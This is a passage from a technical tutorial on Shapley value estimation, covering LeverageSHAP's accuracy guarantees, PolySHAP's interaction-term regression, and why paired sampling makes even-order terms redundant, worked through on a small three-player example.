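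If we drew 98 coalitions by leverage with replacement instead, we would miss a third of those 20 extreme coalitions on average. These misses add sampling error, whereas a coalition with q(S) = 1 adds none, according to Chen and colleagues' variance formula. When the budget covers all 2^d coalitions, every q(S) equals 1, the weights reduce to μ(S), and the result is exact, so LeverageSHAP is consistent. Sampling without replacement helps less as the number of players grows. With 101 players and a budget of 1,010, only about ten draws fall on the 101 single-player coalitions, so repeats are rare even with replacement.

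The independent coin flips make the number of evaluations random. In the ten-player example, the total has a standard deviation of about 12 around the budget of 100. Musco and Witter's guarantee covers this random version, with the budget as the expected number of evaluations. By default, the released code in shapiq instead fixes the number of pairs at each size to the expected number, rounded so that the total is exact. It draws the number at random only if the user asks. In the example, the default gives 10 pairs of sizes one and nine, 11 pairs for each of the next three size pairings, and 6 pairs of five-player coalitions. Fixing the counts makes the number of evaluations predictable and removes a source of noise, so it seems unlikely to hurt accuracy. But it also makes the decisions for different coalitions dependent, and the published proof requires them to be independent.

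### The guarantee

Musco and Witter prove that a budget m of order

d log(d/δ) + d/(εδ)

is enough for the following to hold with probability at least 1 − δ: the weighted squared error of the estimated linear function, over all coalitions, is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible. The first term pays for a sample that measures every coefficient. The second pays for accuracy, and it doubles when we halve either ε or the permitted failure probability δ. Both terms grow almost linearly with the number of players. The bound leaves out constant factors, so it describes how the cost grows and doesn't prescribe a budget.

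This is a statement about the quality of the fit, and users want to know the error in the Shapley values. The equal curvature of the objective connects the two. Let φ be the exact Shapley values, φ̂ the estimate, and R the weighted squared error of the exact fit. Moving from φ to φ̂ raises the weighted squared error by |φ̂ − φ|²/d, whichever direction the move takes. The guarantee limits this increase to εR, so

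|φ̂ − φ|² ≤ ε·d·R.

Musco and Witter state the result relative to the size of the Shapley values, as |φ̂ − φ|² ≤ εγ|φ|². In this section's notation, with the constraint projected out,

γ = |Aφ − b|² / |Aφ|².

The numerator, R, is the variation between coalitions that the best linear function does not explain. The denominator is the variation that this function explains beyond an equal split. For a linear game, γ is zero.

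For the running game, the missed variation R is 124/6, or 20.7, and the explained variation is 2.9, so γ is about 7.2. Removing the three-way term 6u_123 lowers each player's Shapley value by 2, to (3, 4, 0). The differences between players and the explained variation stay the same, but the missed variation falls to 2.7 and γ to 0.92.

A game with a large γ is harder to approximate because the errors of the linear fit act as noise. A sample may contain several coalitions that include player 1 and whose values lie above the linear fit, and the regression then attributes the excess to player 1. The larger these errors are relative to the differences between players, the more coalitions it takes to average them out. For a fixed relative error, the second term of the budget must grow in proportion to γ.

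Computing γ requires the exact Shapley values, so in practice the bound cannot certify the accuracy of a particular estimate. If all players have the same Shapley value, γ becomes infinite because an equal split leaves nothing for the linear function to explain, but the bound in terms of R still works.

### Accuracy on eight datasets

Musco and Witter tested LeverageSHAP on eight datasets with between 4 and 101 features: Iris, California housing, Diabetes, Adult census income, one synthetic set with independent features and another with correlated features, the NHANES health survey, and Communities and Crime. They used tree models, for which a specialised algorithm can compute exact Shapley values. In one comparison, each method had a budget of ten evaluations per feature. For Iris, this budget of 40 evaluations is enough to cover all 16 coalitions, so LeverageSHAP returns the exact values.

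Communities, with 101 features, is a more demanding test. Mean relative errors there were:

| Method | Mean relative error on Communities, m = 10d |
|---|---|
| Plain KernelSHAP | 0.118 |
| Optimised KernelSHAP (SHAP library) | 0.0231 |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.0139 |

At this budget, LeverageSHAP evaluates about ten coalitions of each size. Plain KernelSHAP draws coalitions of one player about 98 times and coalitions of 50 players about four times.

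LeverageSHAP's error is less than an eighth of plain KernelSHAP's, but much of that gap arises because LeverageSHAP also adds each coalition's complement and avoids repeated coalitions, while plain KernelSHAP does neither. The SHAP library's version of KernelSHAP adds complements too, and it enumerates all coalitions of the smallest and largest sizes where the budget allows. LeverageSHAP's error is 40% below that version's, which better indicates how much sampling by leverage score contributes.

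Chen and colleagues isolated the sampling rule more cleanly by changing only the sampling probabilities in the estimator. They used the same collection of datasets, gradient-boosted trees and 100 random seeds. Leverage sampling did better than kernel sampling, although they describe the two rules as broadly comparable. In the regression estimators, sampling with replacement was more accurate than sampling without it on some datasets, so avoiding repeats doesn't always help at small budgets. They explained only one prediction per dataset, so the ranking could differ for other predictions.

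### Guarantees for KernelSHAP

When Musco and Witter published their guarantee, the only guarantee for KernelSHAP was Covert and Lee's proof of convergence. Chen and colleagues have since proved finite-sample guarantees for both KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP in a single framework. The framework has three components: a sampling rule, whether to sample with or without replacement, and whether to solve the sampled regression or use an unbiased estimator like Covert and Lee's.

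For regression with replacement, the number of draws needed to bring |φ̂ − φ| below ε with probability 1 − δ is of order

V/(δε²) + η log(d/δ).

Here η is the largest value of ℓ(S)/p(S), so it is large when the rule neglects an influential coalition. The other quantity is

V = d · Σ ℓ(S) w(s) e(S)² / p(S),

where e(S) is the error of the exact linear fit on coalition S. A coalition adds most to V when it is influential, fits badly and rarely comes up. For leverage sampling, η is d−1 and V is d(d−1)R, which reproduces Musco and Witter's bound. For KernelSHAP, η is roughly (d/2) log d.

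LeverageSHAP's remaining theoretical advantage is a factor of log d in the worst case, which is modest for realistic numbers of players. Chen and colleagues show that, for large samples, the ratio of two rules' mean squared errors approaches the ratio of their values of V. From their formulas, KernelSHAP's mean squared error can range from 0.57 to 1.6 times that of leverage sampling with ten players, and from 0.10 to 2.6 times with 100. The advantage therefore limits how badly LeverageSHAP can do by comparison, but KernelSHAP can still be more accurate on a given game.

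Which rule is better depends on where the linear fit's errors are largest. V is smallest when p(S) is proportional to |e(S)|√(ℓ(S)w(s)). If the errors are equally large for all coalitions, the best rule is the geometric mean of the kernel and leverage rules, which Chen and colleagues also study. It draws a coalition size s with probability proportional to 1/√(s(d−s)).

| Sampling rule | Probability of size 1, d = 10 | Probability of size 5, d = 10 | Best when the linear fit's errors are |
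|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 0.196 | 0.071 | largest for very small and very large coalitions |
| Geometric mean | 0.151 | 0.090 | equally large at every size |
| Leverage | 0.111 | 0.111 | largest for mid-sized coalitions |

If a game is linear except for one pairwise interaction, u_12, leverage sampling is the best possible rule among those that depend only on coalition size. The linear fit gives half of the interaction to each of the two players, so it is off by 1/2 on every coalition that contains exactly one of them and exact on all others. Leverage sampling is optimal here because the share of such coalitions at size s is proportional to s(d−s). By Chen and colleagues' large-sample ratio, KernelSHAP's mean squared error on this game is 15% higher than LeverageSHAP's with ten players and 76% higher with 100, if neither method adds complements.

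Chen and colleagues constructed a game that favours KernelSHAP over leverage sampling. A coalition's worth depends only on its size and is linear in that size, except for a bump at a few of the smallest and largest sizes. Leverage sampling rarely draws coalitions of those sizes, and its mean squared error is larger than KernelSHAP's by a factor of order d/log d. Sampling without replacement can remove this weakness, but only at larger budgets. For example, if the bump affects only sizes 1 and d−1, LeverageSHAP includes every affected coalition once the budget reaches about d².

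The geometric mean is never worse than leverage sampling by more than a constant factor, and on this game it is better by a factor of order √d. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) cites this game as one where the geometric mean does worse, which is the opposite of Chen and colleagues' result. Its own analysis also favours the geometric mean. For the unbiased estimator on games whose values stay within a fixed bound, it finds that leverage and kernel sampling both need on the order of (d log d/ε²) log(1/δ) evaluations. The geometric mean removes the log d factor, and Li and colleagues prove that no other size-based rule gives a smaller bound in their framework. The factor in their bound that depends on the sampling rule falls by only about 4% with ten players and by 21% with 100.

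Li and colleagues' result doesn't carry over directly to LeverageSHAP's regression, where the noise comes from the linear fit's errors rather than the values themselves. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, leverage sampling was slightly more accurate than the geometric mean. We would expect this from V if the linear fit's errors were largest for mid-sized coalitions, as they are with a pairwise interaction.

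## PolySHAP: adding interaction terms in the unanimity basis

KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP sample coalitions differently, but both fit a linear function, and the errors of that fit are the main source of noise in their estimates. PolySHAP reduces these errors by fitting a polynomial that also has terms for groups of players. It then returns the polynomial's Shapley values, which are easy to compute from its coefficients. Fumagalli and colleagues presented the method at ICLR 2026.

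### The unanimity basis

PolySHAP's polynomial is a weighted sum of the functions u_T that define the running game. Game theorists call u_T a unanimity game because it equals 1 if every member of T is present and 0 otherwise. Grabisch (2016) points out in *Bases and transforms of set functions* that u_T is also a monomial. If x_i is 1 when player i is present and 0 when it is absent, u_T is the product of the x_i over the members of T, so a weighted sum of these functions is a polynomial in the x_i.

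Every game is a weighted sum of these functions in exactly one way. To find the coefficients, start with single players, where the coefficient of {i} is ν({i}). Then move up through the sizes. The coefficient of T is whatever part of ν(T) the proper subsets of T have not already explained. In the running game, the coefficient of {1,2} is 7 − 1 − 2 = 4, and the coefficient of {1,3} is 1 − 1 − 0 = 0. The coefficient of {1,2,3} is 13 minus the coefficients of all smaller sets, or 13 − 1 − 2 − 0 − 4 − 0 − 0 = 6. Each step has only one possible answer, so the representation is unique. Written out in full, the coefficient is

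a_T = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|R|) ν(R),

where the sum runs over all subsets R of T. Combinatorics calls these numbers Möbius coefficients, and game theory calls them Harsanyi dividends. In the rent example, the coefficient of {area, distance} is the extra rent that the flat's size and location produce together, beyond what each adds on its own to the average flat.

The Shapley values follow directly from the coefficients. Splitting each one equally among the members of its set, as we did for the running game, works for any game. The Shapley value of player i is

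φ_i = Σ a_T / |T|,

where the sum runs over every set T that contains i. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, credit this formula to Harsanyi's work of 1963. For an arbitrary game it saves no work, because there are 2^d − 1 coefficients and finding them takes the value of every coalition. For a polynomial with a few hundred terms, it takes almost no time.

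KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP also work in this basis, but they use only the d functions where T contains a single player, so no coefficient has to be divided among players.

The unanimity functions are not orthogonal, which Grabisch counts as a drawback. With two players, for example, u_1 and u_2 both equal 1 on the coalition {1,2}, so their inner product is not zero. In a regression, the coefficient of one term therefore depends on which other terms are in the polynomial. In the running game, the coefficient of u_1 is 5 in the linear fit, 0 in the second-order fit and 1 in the exact representation.

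### The algorithm

The user chooses an *interaction frontier*, a collection of sets of two or more players. The polynomial has a term for each individual player and each set in the frontier. The regression has d' columns, where d' is d plus the number of sets in the frontier. With an empty frontier, the regression is the same as KernelSHAP's.

1. Subtract ν(∅) from every value of the game.
2. Sample m coalitions and evaluate the game on each. The budget m must be larger than d'.
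3. Build a matrix with one row per sampled coalition S and one column per term T. The entry is 1 if T is a subset of S and 0 otherwise.
4. Multiply each row and its target ν(S) by √(μ(S)/p(S)), where p(S) is the probability of drawing S.
5. Find the coefficients φ_T that minimise the sum of squared errors, subject to the condition that all d' of them add up to ν(D).
6. Split each coefficient equally among the members of its set. The estimate for player i is the sum of φ_T/|T| over every T that contains i.

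The condition in step 5 is the efficiency constraint. Every u_T equals 1 on the full coalition, so the polynomial's value there is the sum of its coefficients. Software can impose the condition by projection, as in LeverageSHAP, but each term now starts with an equal share, ν(D)/d', instead of each player starting with ν(D)/d.

Larger coalitions give denser rows. With ten players and all pairs in the frontier, each row has 55 entries. The row for a one-player coalition has a single non-zero entry, while the row for a nine-player coalition has 45.

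### The running game at order 2

With all three pairs in the frontier, the regression matrix for the running game has six columns. All six coalitions other than ∅ and D have weight 1, and we can find the best fit without solving a linear system.

A polynomial of order 2 has no u_123 term, so its Möbius coefficient for {1,2,3} is zero. The sum of its values on the three pairs, minus the sum of its values on the three single players, must therefore equal its value on D, which the constraint sets at 13. In the actual game, this difference is 7 + 1 + 2 − 1 − 2 − 0 = 7. Spreading the gap of 6 evenly over the six coalitions gives the smallest squared error, so the fit raises each pair's value by 1 and lowers each single player's value by 1.

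| Coalition | Columns equal to 1 | ν(S) | Order-2 fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {2} | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| {3} | 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| {1,2} | 1, 2, 12 | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| {1,3} | 1, 3, 13 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| {2,3} | 2, 3, 23 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| {1,2,3} | all six | 13 | 13 | 0 |

The coefficients are 0, 1 and −1 for players 1, 2 and 3, and 7, 3 and 3 for the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}. Splitting each pair's coefficient equally between its two players gives player 1 a value of 0 + 7/2 + 3/2 = 5. Player 2 gets 1 + 7/2 + 3/2 = 6, and player 3 gets −1 + 3/2 + 3/2 = 2. These are the exact Shapley values, although the polynomial is wrong on every intermediate coalition. The squared residuals add up to 6, compared with 124 for the linear fit.

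The regression replaces the last term of the exact representation, 6u_123, with its best second-order approximation, which has coefficients of −1 for each player and 3 for each pair. These coefficients add up to 6, and each player's share of them is −1 + 3/2 + 3/2 = 2, the same as its share of 6u_123. Deleting 6u_123 instead would give (3, 4, 0) and leave 6 of the 13 units unallocated.

This replacement also changes what the coefficients mean. Players 1 and 3 produce nothing extra as a pair, but {1,3} has a fitted coefficient of 3 because the coefficient now includes their part in the three-way interaction.

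### Why the Shapley values survive

The Shapley values are correct for any frontier, not only for complete orders. Fumagalli and colleagues prove this with a projection lemma, which has a short geometric form.

Measure the distance between two functions f and g by

‖f − g‖² = Σ μ(S)(f(S) − g(S))²,

summed over the coalitions between ∅ and D. Let 𝓛 be the set of linear functions whose coefficients add up to ν(D), and let 𝓟 be the set of polynomials on the chosen terms that meet the same condition. Every member of 𝓛 is also in 𝓟, because 𝓟 has a column for every player.

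Let p be the polynomial in 𝓟 closest to ν. The error ν − p is then at right angles to every direction in which we can move within 𝓟, since otherwise a small move would bring p closer. For any linear function ℓ in 𝓛, the step from p to ℓ stays within 𝓟, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖ν − ℓ‖² = ‖ν − p‖² + ‖p − ℓ‖².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on ℓ, so the linear function closest to ν is also the one closest to p. By the least-squares theorem, its coefficients are the Shapley values of both ν and p. Equal splitting recovers these values from the coefficients of p.

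In other words, projecting a game onto the larger space first doesn't change its later projection onto the linear one. PolySHAP is therefore consistent. If it evaluates every coalition and gives each its kernel weight, it returns the exact values whichever sets are in the frontier. The running game shows this for six choices:

| Frontier | Columns | Coefficients of players 1, 2, 3 | Coefficients of frontier sets | Sum of squared residuals |
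|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5, 6, 2 | – | 124 |
| {1,3} | 4 | 1, 6, −2 | 8 | 60 |
| {1,2} | 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 10 | 24 |
| {1,2,3} | 4 | 2.2, 3.2, −0.8 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| All pairs | 6 | 0, 1, −1 | 7, 3, 3 | 6 |
| All pairs and {1,2,3} | 7 | 1, 2, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 6 | 0 |

Each row gives Shapley values of (5, 6, 2), even the second, which has a badly chosen frontier. It includes a term for {1,3}, whose Möbius coefficient is zero, and omits both of the game's interactions.

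Leaving out interactions is harmless at full budget, but the proof needs a column for every player because 𝓛 must lie inside 𝓟. If we keep all three pairs but drop the column for player 3, the full regression returns the wrong values, (4.8, 5.8, 2.4). The SHAP library's feature selection causes the same problem for KernelSHAP.

Other surrogates don't have this property automatically. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues describe several methods that fit gradient-boosted trees or a sparse set of Fourier functions to the sampled values and return the Shapley values of the fitted function. If the game doesn't have that form, the estimates can remain wrong however many coalitions the method evaluates. RegressionMSR, a tree-based method, corrects for the remaining errors to make its estimates consistent, but PolySHAP needs no correction. Fumagalli and colleagues also contrast PolySHAP with a regularised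 regression on Möbius coefficients, published by Mohammadi and colleagues in 2025, which converges to the Shapley values only if it includes all higher-order interactions.

### The same fit as an interaction index

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) had already studied PolySHAP's full regression in *Faith-Shap*, for the case where the frontier contains every set of up to k players. They wanted to report the interactions themselves, for example to credit a phrase in a sentence as well as its individual words. PolySHAP computes the same coefficients, then splits each interaction's coefficient among its players.

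Shapley's four properties no longer determine a unique interaction index when groups can receive credit. The older Shapley interaction index does not satisfy efficiency. The Shapley–Taylor index satisfies all four properties but adds a fifth condition, which assigns high-order effects to the largest sets it reports. Tsai and colleagues instead require the index to solve a weighted regression on the game's values, and with this requirement the four properties again determine a unique index. The regression weights are the Shapley kernel, with infinite weight on ∅ and D. *Learning to Understand* (2024) describes these indices in the same geometric terms, as projections onto the span of products of at most a given number of inputs.

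Tsai and colleagues also derive a closed form for the coefficients. At order 2, their formula replaces u_T, for a set T of t ≥ 3 players, with the following coefficients:

- −2(t−2)/(t(t+1)) for each player in T
- 6/(t(t+1)) for each pair in T

For t = 3 these are −1/6 and 1/2, and multiplying by 6 gives the −1 and 3 in the running game. Each player's share is 1/t for any t, as the consistency proof requires. At order 1, the formula reduces to the equal split of 1/t per player.

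One of their examples shows how much projection and truncation can differ. Eleven people work on a task. A group of two or more produces one unit per member, minus 0.1 for each pair because any two people may fail to cooperate. A person working alone produces nothing. The whole team produces 11 − 5.5 = 5.5, so each person's Shapley value is 0.5.

The exact Möbius coefficients of this game are hard to interpret. Because of the rule about working alone, they are 0 for single people, 1.9 for pairs and −3 for groups of three, and they keep alternating in sign until they reach −11 for the whole team. Keeping only the terms up to order 2 would give each person 10 × 1.9/2 = 9.5, which is 19 times the correct value of 0.5. The second-order fit instead gives about 0.95 for each person and −0.091 for each pair, close to the 1 and −0.1 in the description of the task. Splitting each pair's term equally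 between its two members then gives each person 0.5.

The result depends on the weights as well as the terms. Tsai and colleagues also extend the equal-weight regression behind the Banzhaf values to higher orders, which gives a different index, Faith-Banzhaf. For the running game at order 2, that regression gives coefficients of −0.5, 0.5 and −1.5 for the players and the same 7, 3 and 3 for the pairs. Splitting each pair's coefficient equally between its two players gives totals of (4.5, 5.5, 1.5), the Banzhaf values. The projection argument works for these weights too, but it preserves the result of the linear fit with the same weights.

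### What changes on a sample

If PolySHAP and KernelSHAP agree when they have every coalition, any advantage for PolySHAP must come from how it handles a sample. The projection lemma holds for any set of rows, so fitting a polynomial to the sampled coalitions, then fitting a linear function to the polynomial's values on those same coalitions, gives KernelSHAP's estimate. PolySHAP uses the same polynomial but takes its exact Shapley values, which is equivalent to fitting the linear function on all 2^d coalitions.

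The difference between the two estimates is therefore the error that KernelSHAP would make on the fitted polynomial with this sample. PolySHAP removes most of KernelSHAP's sampling error if the polynomial is close to the game, but if the sample is too small to determine the polynomial well, it computes the exact Shapley values of a poor surrogate. When the sample includes the complement of every sampled coalition, adding the order-2 pair terms does not change the estimate.

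The smallest workable sample in the running game contains five of the six intermediate coalitions. With ∅ and D, this makes a budget of seven, one more than the number of columns. The second-order polynomial has five free coefficients after the constraint, so it fits all five sampled values exactly, and the whole gap of 6 falls on the missing coalition. If that coalition is {3}, the polynomial gives it a value of −6 instead of 0, and PolySHAP returns (6, 7, 0). KernelSHAP does better on this sample, returning (4.5, 5.5, 3).

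PolySHAP's squared error, summed over the players, is 6 in each of the six samples of this size. KernelSHAP's ranges from 1.5 to 13.5 and averages 7.75. PolySHAP is slightly more accurate on average, but we might have expected a much bigger gain, because the linear fit's squared residuals are about 20 times larger. PolySHAP's regression has as many free coefficients as coalitions, so it has no surplus data to average out the error.

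### Full and partial frontiers

The condition that m exceed d' limits which frontiers are practical. Fumagalli and colleagues use the name *k-additive* for the frontier that contains every set of two to k players. We call this the full frontier of order k. The number of columns it needs is the sum of C(d, j) for j from 1 to k:

| Players | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 175 |
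| 30 | 30 | 465 | 4,525 |
| 101 | 101 | 5,151 | 171,801 |

The SHAP library's default budget of 2d + 2,048 evaluations exceeds the number of columns for up to 65 players at order 2 and up to 23 at order 3. Near these limits the fit has almost no surplus data, so the practical limits are lower.

A *partial* frontier contains every set up to the largest order that fits the budget, plus some of the sets of the next size, which can use up the remainder. Small sets come first because their columns are non-zero more often, which makes their coefficients less sensitive to noise. When coalition sizes are sampled uniformly, as in LeverageSHAP, a given player appears in half of the sampled coalitions, a given pair in just under a third, and a given group of three in just under a quarter.

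Fumagalli and colleagues tested frontiers containing half of the highest-order sets. For games with many players, they also tested one with d·log C(d, 3) sets of three, where d is the number of players. If the logarithm is natural, that is about 250 of the 4,060 possible sets for 30 players and about 1,200 of 166,650 for 101 players. Partial frontiers improved the estimates, but full frontiers gave the largest gains where the budget allowed them.

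The definition doesn't specify which sets of the next order to include. All choices are consistent, but some are more useful than others. In the table of frontiers above, adding the pair {1,2} to the linear fit reduces the squared residuals from 124 to 24, while adding {1,3} reduces them only to 60. We could tell which pair was better only because we knew the whole game. Fumagalli and colleagues leave detecting important interactions to future work, and suggest that for data on a graph, the connections between nodes could guide the choice.

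### The cost of the regression

Solving the regression takes on the order of m·d'² + d'³ operations. Converting the coefficients into Shapley values adds at most d·d', which is negligible. The total grows linearly with the number of evaluations, m, but at least quadratically with the number of terms, d'. For 30 players and 10,000 evaluations, m·d'² is about 2 billion operations at order 2 and 200 billion at order 3.

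Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues call the algorithm prohibitively slow at order 2 and above. That seems too strong for moderate numbers of players, since a laptop can do 2 billion operations of this kind in about a second. Fumagalli and colleagues found that evaluating the game usually takes longer than the regression, although the regression time becomes noticeable when the model is very fast, as with small decision trees. For 101 players, however, the objection clearly holds at order 3, because even the smallest workable matrix would have about 171,801 rows and as many columns and take up roughly 236 gigabytes in double precision.

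### The guarantee and the sampling rule

Musco and Witter's guarantee for LeverageSHAP extends to the larger regression, with d' in place of d in the budget and the best polynomial on the chosen terms in place of the best linear function. Projection turns this into a bound on the Shapley values. Let R' be the weighted squared error of the best polynomial, using the weights w(s) from the LeverageSHAP analysis. The fitted polynomial differs from the best one by at most εR' in squared distance, and projecting that difference onto the linear functions cannot make it longer. Hence

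|φ̂ − φ|² ≤ ε·d·R'.

The bound has the same form as LeverageSHAP's, except that R' is the variation missed by the polynomial rather than by the linear function. For large budgets, ε is proportional to d'/m, so the bound at a fixed budget is proportional to d'·R'. Adding terms improves it only if R' falls by a larger factor than d' grows. In the running game, order 2 doubles the number of columns but reduces the missed variation from 20.7 to 1, so the bound clearly improves. With 30 players, order 2 has 15.5 times as many columns as order 1, so it has to remove about 94% of the missed variation before the bound improves.

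This guarantee assumes that the sampling follows the leverage scores of the matrix with d' columns. In their experiments, Fumagalli and colleagues used the first-order scores, drawing coalition sizes uniformly as LeverageSHAP does. They know of no closed form for the higher-order scores, but they observed little difference between the two sets of scores and recommend the first-order ones.

We can check this for full frontiers, because symmetry makes the scores depend only on coalition size. With ten players and order 2, sampling by the exact scores would draw a coalition of size one with probability 0.064 and one of size five with probability 0.145, whereas the first-order rule gives both sizes probability 0.111. The first-order rule therefore draws somewhat too few mid-sized coalitions, which carry most of the information about pairs. The number of draws in the guarantee grows with the largest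 ratio of a coalition's leverage score to its sampling probability. Using the first-order scores raises that ratio by a factor of about 1.4 when d = 20 and 1.5 when d = 100, so the guarantee still holds with moderately more draws.

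## Paired sampling and why it makes even orders redundant

Paired sampling evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement. In a three-player game, a sample that contains {1} also contains {2,3}. Covert and Lee proposed this for KernelSHAP in 2021, and it has since become standard. Musco and Witter attribute the benefit to balance, since every player then appears in exactly half of the sampled coalitions. In the four-coalition example for KernelSHAP, player 3 appeared only once and received too much credit, which pairing would have prevented.

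With paired sampling, KernelSHAP's linear fit gives the same Shapley estimates as a second-order PolySHAP fit, although the linear fit has no terms for pairs of players. Balance alone doesn't explain this, so we split the game into two parts to see why it happens.

### Odd and even parts

Write Sᶜ for the complement of S. Every game is the sum of an odd part and an even part:

ν_odd(S) = (ν(S) − ν(Sᶜ))/2 and ν_even(S) = (ν(S) + ν(Sᶜ))/2.

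Replacing a coalition with its complement reverses the sign of the odd part and leaves the even part unchanged. In the running game, {3} is worth 0 and {1,2} is worth 7. The even part is 3.5 on both, and the odd part is −3.5 on {3} and 3.5 on {1,2}.

Shapley values depend only on the odd part. If S has s members, including player i, the coefficient of ν(S) in φ_i is 1/(d·C(d−1, s−1)), as in the proof of the least-squares theorem. The complement has size d−s and leaves out i, so its coefficient is −1/(d·C(d−1, d−s)). Since C(d−1, d−s) = C(d−1, s−1), the two coefficients are equal and opposite. An even function has the same value on both coalitions, so its contributions cancel. Grouping the terms in pairs gives

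φ_i = (1/d) Σ [ν(S) − ν(Sᶜ)] / C(d−1, |S|−1),

where the sum runs over the coalitions that contain i. For player 1 in the running game, the differences are −1 for {1}, 7 for {1,2}, −1 for {1,3} and 13 for D. The formula gives (−1 + 7/2 − 1/2 + 13)/3 = 5, as before.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues prove the result in much the same way. They note that several earlier works, including a 2023 thesis by Wendler, had found an equivalent fact about Fourier coefficients.

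### How pairing splits the regression

Let g be the function we are fitting and e(S) = ν(S) − g(S) its error. The error on S is e_even(S) + e_odd(S), and the error on the complement is e_even(S) − e_odd(S). When we square both and add them, the cross terms cancel:

e(S)² + e(Sᶜ)² = 2e_odd(S)² + 2e_even(S)².

All the methods here give a coalition and its complement the same regression weight. The least-squares objective on a paired sample is therefore the sum of two separate objectives, one involving only the odd parts of ν and g and the other only the even parts. The efficiency constraint also splits, because it requires each part of g to equal ν(D)/2 on the full coalition.

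A linear function leaves no freedom in the even part. Its values on S and Sᶜ always add up to ν(D), so its even part is ν(D)/2 everywhere. A paired linear fit is therefore a fit to the odd part alone, and each pair contributes a single equation,

Σ_{i∈S} φ_i ≈ (ν(D) + ν(S) − ν(Sᶜ))/2.

In an unpaired sample, the even part of the error doesn't cancel and acts as noise in the estimates.

Now add a term for players 1 and 2. We can write

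u_12 = ½u_1 + ½u_2 − ½h_12,

where h_12 is 1 if exactly one of the two players is present and 0 otherwise. Swapping a coalition for its complement doesn't change h_12, so h_12 is even. The other two terms are the equal split that turns a pair's coefficient into Shapley values. Any second-order polynomial is therefore a linear function, whose coefficients are the polynomial's own Shapley values, plus an even function. On a paired sample, the choice of even function has no effect on which linear function fits best. The second-order fit must then have the same Shapley values as the linear fit.

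The errors of the two full fits to the running game show the split. The odd columns give the value for the single player in each pair, and its complement has the same value with the opposite sign.

| Pair | Linear fit, odd error | Linear fit, even error | Order-2 fit, odd error | Order-2 fit, even error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} and {2,3} | 1 | −5 | 1 | 0 |
| {2} and {1,3} | 1 | −5 | 1 | 0 |
| {3} and {1,2} | 1 | −3 | 1 | 0 |

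The odd errors are identical. The pair terms remove only the even errors, and paired sampling makes those harmless without fitting them.

### Two pairs in the running game

Suppose we sample {1} with {2,3} and {2} with {1,3}. The first pair gives φ_1 = (13 + 1 − 2)/2 = 6, and the second gives φ_2 = (13 + 2 − 1)/2 = 7. The constraint leaves 0 for player 3. The estimate is therefore (6, 7, 0), while the exact values are (5, 6, 2).

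The other two choices of two pairs give (6, 4, 3) and (3, 7, 3). All three estimates have a squared error of 6, summed over the players. The twelve samples of four coalitions that don't consist of two complementary pairs have an average squared error of 22.3.

The remaining error comes from the three-way interaction. If we remove 6u_123, the full coalition is worth 7 and no other value changes. The same two pairs now give φ_1 = (7 + 1 − 2)/2 = 3, φ_2 = (7 + 2 − 1)/2 = 4 and φ_3 = 7 − 3 − 4 = 0, which are the exact Shapley values. The unpaired sample {1}, {2}, {3} and {1,2} gives (2.6, 3.6, 0.8) for the same game.

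Paired equations are exact for any game without interactions among three or more players. An interaction between two players counts fully on the right-hand side if both are in S, half if only one is, and not at all if neither is. Splitting the interaction equally between the two players gives the same totals for S.

### From a variance argument to an equivalence

Covert and Lee justified pairing by its effect on variance. Their theorem covers the unbiased version of KernelSHAP, which is easier to analyse, and it compares n pairs with 2n independent draws so that both use the same number of evaluations. Let Z be the 0/1 vector of a random coalition. The difference between the two covariance matrices depends on

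G = −Cov(Z·ν(Z), (1−Z)·ν(1−Z)).

If G is positive semidefinite, pairing doesn't increase the variance of any player's estimate, or of any weighted sum of those estimates. Covert and Lee could not show that G is positive semidefinite for every game, but they proved that its diagonal entries are never negative. Each player belongs to exactly one coalition in each pair, so the diagonal entry for player i equals the square of the average of Z_i·ν(Z).

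This weaker result doesn't imply that pairing lowers the variance of each individual Shapley estimate, although they interpret it that way. The diagonal of G describes the vector b in the regression formula, and converting b into Shapley estimates mixes its entries. For example, in a three-player game where each single player is worth 1, each pair is worth −1 and the full coalition is worth 0, the diagonal entries of G are all 1/36. But drawing {1} and drawing {2,3} give the same unbiased estimate, (2, −1, −1), so evaluating both is no better than evaluating one. For the same number of evaluations, pairing doubles the variance for every player.

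Covert and Lee found no comparable condition for KernelSHAP itself, but pairing helped both versions in their experiments:

| Dataset | KernelSHAP: samples needed without pairing, as a multiple of those needed with it | Unbiased version: same ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Bank marketing | 7.4 | 1.9 |
| German credit | 13.7 | 41.3 |
| Breast cancer subtypes | 2.5 | 2.2 |

The average for KernelSHAP is about 9. These figures are based on sample counts, so if a pair counts as one sample, the savings in evaluations are half as large. The ratio of 41.3 may be partly due to the unbiased version using raw model outputs. A constant added to every output is an even function, so pairing removes the noise it causes.

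Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that paired KernelSHAP is exact for games with interactions between at most two players, provided the regression matrix has rank d−1. This requires at least d−1 pairs. They also describe the condition as any d−1 linearly independent coalitions plus their complements, which is not quite enough. When d = 3, the vectors for {1} and {2,3} are linearly independent, but the two coalitions are complements and form only one pair. The all-ones vector must also lie outside the span of the coalition vectors.

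Mayer and Wüthrich suggest using the result as a test. If every valid choice of d−1 pairs gives the same estimate, they conclude that the game has no interactions beyond pairs. In the running game, the three estimates differ, which reveals the three-way interaction. But the test can miss higher-order interactions, because paired KernelSHAP is exact whenever the odd part of the game is linear. For example, consider a four-player game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it has an odd number of members and 0 otherwise. This game is purely even, so every valid choice of pairs correctly gives each player zero, although the game has interactions among three and four players.

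They also proved a similar result for sampling orders of arrival. For a game with interactions between at most two players, one order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values. Unlike paired KernelSHAP, this method also gives exact values for any group of players who interact only in pairs and only with each other, however complicated the rest of the game is. In a five-player example, it gave the exact value of −0.8153 for player 1, while KernelSHAP with 100 random pairs gave −0.8593.

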